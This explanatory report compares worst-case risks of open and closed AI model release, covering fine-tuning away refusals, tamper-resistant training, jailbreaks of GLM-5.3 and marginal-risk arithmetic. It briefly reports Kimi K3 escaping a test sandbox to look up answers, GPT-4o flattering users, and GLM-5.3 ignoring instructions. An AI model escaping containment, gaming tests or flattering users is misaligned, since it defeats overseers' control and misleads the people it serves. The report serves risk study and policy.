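# Open or Closed Release of Highly Capable AI: Comparing the Worst Cases

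## What open and closed release are, and who might misuse a model

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who else may run it. In an open release, the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and how. People have long argued about this choice in terms of competition, research and privacy, but the stakes are higher once a model can help someone do serious damage. Open release gives everyone that ability, including people who would misuse it, while closed release limits it to the company and those it lets in, who might also misuse it.

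### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. When a user types a question, the program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The values of the weights give the model its abilities, such as translating Malay or finding a flaw in a web server. Someone who has the weights and the hardware to run the model needs nothing more from the developer.

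Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the sizes involved. Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for any single token. At four bits per weight, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder because different tokens use different weights, so all of the weights have to be in fast memory at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which make up one full server and barely hold the model. With B200 chips, it takes at least sixteen.

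Few hobbyists will buy such a machine, but a university, a mid-sized company or a criminal gang with money can, and others can rent time on one from a cloud provider. Many open models also run on far less powerful hardware. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked at the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. The cost of hardware therefore limits who can run the very best open models, but it doesn't stop people who can pay for it.

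Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of new examples, which shifts the weights toward the behaviour in those examples. It costs far less than the original training, which for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This saving is a large part of the appeal of open models. For example, the makers of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for the languages of Southeast Asia, started from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and did not have to pay for a base model of their own (People's Daily Online, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

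Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. These refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can also train it to stop refusing. Trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, or measure against misuse. Other safeguards, such as filters on what users ask and bans on abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them.

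Open models are often called "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In ordinary software, the term means that the full source code is available with few conditions on its use. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use and change the model but could not recreate it from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, since the weights are enough.

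### From internal use to published weights

There are several arrangements between keeping a model entirely in-house and letting anyone download it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. The table simplifies their scheme, adds a row for selected partners, and shows what a developer can still do in each case.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
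|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Google's Flamingo | Everything, including never releasing it |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Choose the partners, watch their use, end their access |
| Public app or paid interface | Anyone with an account | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Filter requests, ban accounts, repair a flaw for all users at once, switch the model off |
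| Paid interface with fine-tuning | Customers, who may also adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-5 | The same, over a model whose behaviour the customer has partly changed |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Set licence terms and offer updates that nobody has to install |

Two of these examples, Fable and Mythos, share the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can pay to use it, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those two fields can apply for Mythos and go through a verification programme.

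On its support site, Anthropic describes the safeguards in the previous versions, Fable 5 and 5.1. Automated checks examined every request, and a less capable model answered any that concerned offensive hacking or fell into a large class of biology questions equally useful for medicine or a weapon. This also affected legitimate users. When Moonshot AI tested Fable 5 on 80 of its own coding tasks, some of them about security, the checks diverted 13 and Fable refused one more.

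The biggest change in the table comes at the last step. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the dividing line at the point where outsiders can download the weights. Until then, a developer can tighten its filters, cut off a customer, monitor use or shut the model down, but afterwards it can do none of these. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a model down, which will stop casual users but not determined ones, because other people have copies and can upload them elsewhere. Licences are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

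An open developer therefore has its main influence before publication, and Moonshot AI tried to use it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a good deal of further training. The company had put the model's weights on Hugging Face by early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before that, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not advance what freely available models can do.

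*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3, the model it replaced, solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the new model's score by about a tenth, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

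This report uses "holder" to mean anyone who can run a model without another's permission. A partner with access to Mythos is not a holder, because Anthropic can end that access. Closed release keeps the number of holders at one, or close to it, as long as nobody steals the weights. Under open release, everyone who has the weights and a machine to run them on is a holder, and no one can reduce that number afterwards.

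### Malicious and irresponsible actors

A malicious actor intends serious harm. Zhang proposes that developers describe such actors by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a group that wants to start an epidemic might have money, a rented laboratory and two years to spare, but no one who has ever worked with viruses. It would mostly lack know-how, particularly the kind that an experienced colleague supplies when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. A capable model might provide that know-how. An eighteen-year-old working alone with the same aim and no laboratory would get the same advice but could do much less with it. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker before they test a model, because a finding that the model "does not help much" means little without knowing which attacker it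 applies to.

Irresponsible actors intend no harm but take risks that other people would have to bear. For example, a hobbyist might download a model and set it up as an agent, which can act through software tools as well as answer questions. The hobbyist might give it an email account, a credit card and unrestricted internet access, tell it to make some money, and leave it running unsupervised overnight. A laboratory can take a similar risk by running an agent in a test environment that nobody has checked for security holes.

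The holes are real. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 came under scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and went online to find the answers to the test it was taking. That agent was only looking for test answers and at least had a sandbox around it, whereas the hobbyist's agent has none.

Users can also be irresponsible without realizing it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

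The distinction between malicious and careless actors matters because the same measure can work on one and fail on the other. Malicious actors will strip out a model's safeguards, while careless ones will mostly leave the model unchanged, so sensible defaults do some good even in an open release. But there are presumably far more careless people than murderous ones, and vetting customers for bad intentions won't catch the careless.

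Neither definition requires the actor to be an outsider, and keeping the weights closed does not protect against those who already have them. A developer racing a rival can skip a containment check. An employee can steal the weights or secretly use the model for private ends. A government can order a model for its weapons programme or for surveillance of its opponents. Anthropic has tested for government misuse, and Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction.

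Most discussion of the worst cases concerns four harms. In a biological attack, someone uses a model's help to make and release a pathogen, which may then spread without further effort from the attacker. In a cyberattack, a model finds and exploits flaws in the software of hospitals, banks or power grids faster than their owners can repair them. In a seizure of power, a small group takes over a state using AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, so it no longer needs the cooperation of the many people who could once have refused. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of everyone who runs it, and they cannot stop it. This could happen without malice, for example if a hobbyist left a system running overnight.

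### Where things stand in late 2026

The most capable models are closed and American, while the best open ones are mostly Chinese and some months behind. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that when K3 came out in July, it ranked third in overall intelligence on the tests of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap can disappear on individual tests. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. American companies such as Meta also publish weights, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but has kept its strongest systems closed.

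Open models are widely used. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, and People's Daily Online reports that they have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total. Open models let users keep confidential data on their own machines, study a model closely, or adapt it to a language that no large company supports.

Developers also gain from open release. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own hardware, so K3 could spread much further than Moonshot AI's servers alone would have allowed.

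All of this bears on the average outcome of a release, which may well be good, rather than on the worst case, the most severe outcome that remains plausible. An ability that only closed models have today is likely to appear within months in a model that anyone can download. If the same disasters follow either way, closed release only delays them. But it may also make some disasters permanently less likely or easier to recover from, and it may lead to a different disaster if the few people who hold the weights turn out to be dangerous. The question is whether the worst cases of open and closed release differ in more than timing.

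## How to tell a difference in kind from a difference in timing

People who disagree about whether to release a model are often answering different questions. Some consider the worst plausible outcome, some the expected harm, and some the harm the release would add to what people can already cause. The answers can differ greatly, even for a single model.

In an invented case, a newly published model saves 20,000 lives a year by giving medical advice in places with few doctors. Each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The worst plausible outcome is 10 million deaths. The average toll is 10,000 deaths a year (10 million divided by 1,000), so on average the model saves twice as many people as it kills. If older open models had already put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.9 in 1,000, the new model adds only 0.1 in 1,000,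 or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Without making an arithmetic error, one person can call the release a potential catastrophe, another a great benefit and a third a minor addition to the risk.

These numbers don't show whether keeping the model closed would have prevented the epidemic or just postponed it. Answering that requires comparing how the risk develops over the years under each choice. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how much risk a release adds at the moment it happens.

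### How much one release adds

In 2023, some researchers warned that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both were right, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to move the argument forward by asking researchers to measure marginal risk: the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method, which they adapted from computer security, has six steps:

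1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded only that these studies had not shown that open models made things worse, not that the warnings were wrong.

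They also assessed two threats and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence yet that criminals had successfully used open models for this. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there had already been victims.

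The method can compare the release with different baselines. One is closed release, but Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed model is safe, because the safeguards on paid interfaces can also fail.

They acknowledged that the method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which an AI system takes over, so the method is little help in assessing loss of control. Even for ordinary misuse, the evidence is thin. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

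### What OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to measure this before it published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open model by counting how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the model as released, and that an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. They therefore took the attacker's role themselves, assuming an adversary with strong machine-learning skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

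They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser, expert questions, and laboratory protocols with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles that require breaking into a program to find hidden text.

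They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to simulate an attacker getting around its safeguards. They also measured the result against the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

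The training worked fairly well in biology. The model beat the human expert baseline at long written answers about the stages of a biological attack. On multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it scored one point above o3, though Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. The best models came within five points of human experts on this test. On OpenAI's other biology tests, gpt-oss did worse than o3, and it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On a set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

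After the training, scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking. These were weaknesses of agents in 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the open models of late 2026.

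Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but did not substantially advance what was possible, and this helped OpenAI decide to release it. However, their conclusion depends heavily on what gpt-oss is compared with.

| Comparison | Result for gpt-oss | What it suggests about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions put to the unmodified model | Refused, and so scored zero on attack planning | Harmless |
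| Other open models | About level on some biology tests, a few points ahead on others | Adds a little |
| o3 without refusals | Behind on most tests, level on SecureBio's | No new ability, but many more people get it without safeguards |
| Human experts | Ahead on written answers, behind on finding mistakes in protocols | Worrying in places |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Below it | Acceptable |
| A world without language models | No measurement | Presumably the largest addition |

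The comparison with other open models is also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues did not train those models for harm. With the same training, they might have caught up, in which case gpt-oss added even less. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple.

The "High" level is hard for outsiders to check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. OpenAI only partly met the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". It said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR's review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a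 biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

If the study was right and rival open models were only a few points behind, withholding gpt-oss would have kept its abilities from the public only until a rival gained those points. That looks like a small difference in timing. But it was small because other developers had already published strong models, and those developers could make the same argument about their own next release.

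### How small additions accumulate

A published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Bengio and colleagues objected to marginal risk on these grounds in February 2026, warning that each release can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeated the objection later that year in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommended that developers regularly check whether the overall trend calls for a stricter limit on new releases. This carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. Wallace and colleagues had given a similar warning in the gpt-oss study.

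Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the riskiest model already available. Ten releases that each use the full allowance would multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty-five would multiply it by nearly 11, all without breaking the rule. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can evade such a rule by splitting any increase into smaller steps, and that the problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

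A reader of that post calculated how little risk one developer can add even when the total risk is enormous. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% if there were two developers, so each of the three can truthfully claim to add less than 3 percentage points.

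Even a model that only matches an existing one can add risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, or may find it hard to switch to it. Attackers may also do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Some risks also grow with use. Bad medical advice, for example, harms more people when more people receive it.

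One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. A fixed baseline keeps the steady growth in risk visible. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a company holding itself to the standards of 2023 would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

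This is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues observe that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Yet at least six of the thirteen AI developers with published safety frameworks referred in some way to how risky their models were compared with competitors' models.

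It seems best to report both figures. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic intends to do something like this in its regular risk reports, which should identify models that are dangerous in absolute terms even if they add little to what competitors have already made possible.

The two figures can also differ on timing. One developer's release might bring a danger forward by only a few months, because a rival would soon have published something similar anyway. If all developers held back, no rival would be left to publish, and the danger could be prevented.

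### Three tests

To tell postponing from preventing, one has to follow the risk over time. Choose one harm, such as an engineered epidemic. Let O(t) be the chance that it has happened within t years of the decision if the developer publishes the weights, and C(t) the chance if the developer keeps them. Let L be the lag, the time until an open model matches the closed one. The difference is purely one of timing if, for every harm and every t,

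O(t) = C(t + L)

and if the harm is equally severe and equally easy to recover from in both cases. With a lag of six months, for example, the chance of an epidemic within three years of an open release has to equal the chance within three and a half years under closed release. On a graph, the closed curve is the open curve moved six months to the right.

This definition is strict. At the moment of an open release no harm has happened yet, so O(0) is zero and C(L) must be zero too, which means the closed model must cause no harm during the lag. No real closed model is that safe, so there will always be some deviation, but the deviation matters only if it is large. Three tests follow from the definition.

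*Can each harm happen under both choices?* If a harm is possible under only one choice, its curve rises under that choice and stays at zero under the other, so shifting one curve in time can't make them match. A possible example is a seizure of power by the only company that has a certain model. If the seizure depends on nobody else having a model as good, open release would rule it out.

One test is whether the probability eventually reaches the same level under open and closed release. A delay shifts the probability curve to the right but does not change the height at which it levels off. If an epidemic eventually becomes 30% likely under open release and 10% likely under closed release, then closed release prevents some epidemics rather than only delaying them. Comparing only the worst cases would miss this, because the worst case could be 10 million deaths under both.

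*Can a mistake be undone?* This question applies to both the harm and the decision to release. A hospital can restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, but nobody can bring back the people killed in an epidemic. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. If a model proves after a month to be far more dangerous than the tests suggested, a developer that kept it closed can still respond.

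If a difference fails any one of these tests, it is a difference in kind. The test of final probability is the easiest to misjudge, because a delay alone can change that probability.

### An invented example over 20 years

The following numbers are invented and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose that open release of a certain model creates a 2% risk of catastrophe every year. Under closed release, the yearly rate is 0.5% for the first six months, because safeguards stop most attackers but not all. Then someone else publishes an equally capable model, and the rate becomes 2% here too. To find the total risk over 20 years, multiply together the chances of getting through each period safely and subtract the result from 1:

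Open release: 1 − 0.98^20 = 33.2%

Closed release: 1 − (0.995^0.5 × 0.98^19.5) = 32.7%

Half a year of restriction lowers the total by half a percentage point. If the risk continues at 2% a year, this gap shrinks, and after 100 years the totals are 86.7% without the restriction and 86.6% with it. In this case, closed release does little more than delay the catastrophe.

Now suppose a defence arrives after five years, such as a way to produce vaccines within days, and cuts the risk to 0.1% a year in both cases. The result then depends on whether the restriction lasts the full five years.

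| Assumptions | Total risk over 20 years, open release | Total risk over 20 years, closed release |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, restriction for six months | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Defence after five years, restriction for six months | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Defence after five years, restriction until then | 11.0% | 3.9% |

In the last row, closed release cuts the total risk by almost two thirds. From year 5 onwards, anyone can get the model under either choice, and the yearly risk is the same. Although the restriction is temporary, most of the catastrophes it holds off in those five years never happen, because the defence is in place by the time attackers get the model. The gap does not close within any period that people usually plan for. After 100 years, the total risk is 17.8% under open release and 11.3% under closed release.

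One important assumption here is that the defence arrives on the same date whether release is open or closed. Open models might bring it sooner by helping more people work on it. In this example, open release would do as well as closed release if it brought the defence forward from five years to about one.

The other is that the people who keep the model closed are not dangerous themselves. If the company or its government had an additional 1.5% chance each year of using its exclusive control to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk under closed release would also be 2%, and five years of restriction would gain nothing.

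## What can go wrong when anyone can download the weights

The invented example gave open release four times the yearly risk of closed release. It assumed that safeguards stop most attackers and that publishing the weights removes those safeguards. How realistic this is depends on what the developer loses by publishing the weights, whether any protection can be built into them, and how many of the people who download them are able and willing to do serious harm.

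### Recall, monitoring and bans

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded, and anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept using it.

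Later improvements in safeguards don't reach those copies either. A company that builds a better filter in 2027 can put it in front of a closed model from 2026, but a downloaded model has at most the protection it was released with.

Closed developers can also check who their customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that these controls had been holding criminals back. Hackers who wanted a strong model had to keep opening fake accounts and then get around the model's refusals. Even if they managed both, the company logged everything they did. If anyone later discovered the attack, defenders could learn the attackers' methods, aims and targets from the logs.

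Saxe thought GLM-5.2 ended this dilemma. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026, and many people considered it the first open model capable of long hacking jobs. Attackers could run it on eight NVIDIA H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere", where nobody kept a log. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had similarly warned in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that every ransomware gang would be able to find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for the police.

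The argument is plausible, but Saxe infers the deterrent effect from how little attackers had used AI agents, and there are other explanations for that. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a researcher who thought many of the AI-written attack programs found in practice were poor and said criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. A reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's earlier V4 models, which were also open and strong. The reader guessed that such large models are hard to set up privately, and that the companies that host them for others keep logs too.

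Logging did not stop everyone, either. Anthropic has described criminals and a spying campaign that used its Claude models for much of their hacking. It could do so only because it could monitor those models. Nobody receives comparable information about open models that people run privately, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes the harms of open models hard to study. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

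Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) calls for more open American models and wide access to monitored closed ones, because defenders can use both.

### Protection inside the weights

Once an open model has been downloaded, the only protections left are those trained into its weights. Trained refusals are the weakest of these. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to drop their safeguards. Only one skilled person has to do this for each model, because attackers without that skill can then download the result.

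A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. In biology, several groups have greatly reduced their models' knowledge of dangerous topics this way, and later retraining restored that knowledge less easily than it removes refusals. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering had little effect when OpenAI tried it on the training data for gpt-oss.

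According to Casper and colleagues, filtering lasts better when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering than a narrow topic. It does little to change a model's attitudes, such as its willingness to obey a harmful request. They leave open whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot AI's experience with K3.1 Pro is not encouraging, since filtering lowered the model's score on exploiting software flaws by only about a tenth.

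A model can also look up information it didn't learn in training. In one experiment, a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Human experts search better than laypeople, and perhaps models trained on a subject search better than models that weren't, in which case filtering the training data would still make searches less effective. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

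Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the protection hard to remove. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best held for only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether this kind of resistance can ever be a serious barrier.

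Part of the difficulty is that research groups test their methods against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis and offers a common set of tests, which it uses to evaluate 21 open models against nine kinds of attack. Another recent study found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

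For now, a developer should assume that determined attackers will get the full abilities of any model whose weights it publishes. Few developers test for this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it to be harmful.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, had few of these protections. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the safety non-profit SaferAI tested the model on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons, and found that it refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

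Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave selected partners access first and delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals came with the published weights.

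On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past those refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic says first appeared in its Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model only to trusted defenders in April, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

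Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Irregular, a security research firm, also found GLM-5.3 capable. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a concern for anyone planning to run it unsupervised.

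The 64% to 100% figure matters less than it appears to, because skilled attackers would retrain the model instead of tricking it. Better refusals would mainly have hindered people who couldn't retrain it, at least until someone published a version without refusals.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted the danger was as great as people had made it sound. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that this would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

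Announcements of critical software flaws surged later that month, in what some people called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought the word "fine" had understated the burden of forcing the whole industry to change how it handles software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

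Lambert also pointed to a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser. Epoch built a website that gave an attacker access to files on the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. This is serious, but a criminal would still have to put such a site online, get victims to visit it and make use of the stolen files.

None of this isolates the effect of publishing the weights. Defenders also find and announce flaws, using both closed and open models, and nobody can count the attacks that criminals prepared with private copies of GLM-5.3. The first two months were expensive but not catastrophic, which is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the eventual total damage, because the weights will still be available in ten years, when their holders may have better tools for using them.

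### Why the number of holders matters

Most people who download GLM-5.3 will never attack anyone. The concern is that a very small probability adds up when many people have the chance. Suppose that N people hold a model, that each has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. The probability that one particular holder causes no disaster is 1 − p. To get the probability that none of them does, multiply 1 − p by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

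1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in ten million, the chance grows with the number of holders as follows.

| Holders | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63.2% |
| 100 million | 99.995% |

With ten million holders, the expected number of disasters is one a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is 63% rather than 100% because some years would have two or more and others none.

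Real holders differ enormously in how likely they are to cause a disaster. Suppose ten of the ten million each have a 1 in 10 chance and the rest have none. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, almost the same as before. So the number of downloads alone is a poor measure of the danger. The risk depends on how many holders are both dangerous and capable, and a developer that publishes weights can't stop those few from getting them.

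We can split p into three parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 100,000 holders wants to cause mass death and tries. Of these, 1 in 10 gets the necessary materials, and of those, 1 in 10 has enough skill to succeed with the model's help. Multiplying the three fractions gives a p of one in ten million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Holders | Probability for each holder | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
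|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63.2% |
| The model doesn't help, so only 1 in 1,000 has enough skill | 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% |
| Only 1 in 100 gets the materials | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% |
| Only 1 downloader in 100 has the hardware | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |

Lack of skill has so far been a strong barrier to biological attacks by non-state groups. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the median death toll of such attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. But skill is also the barrier a capable model is most likely to lower, so past failures are a poor guide to future attacks.

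Biological attacks depend heavily on getting materials, while hacking needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that much stricter checks could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from models that help invent new weapons. Such checks work whether the attacker got information from an open model, a closed one or a library.

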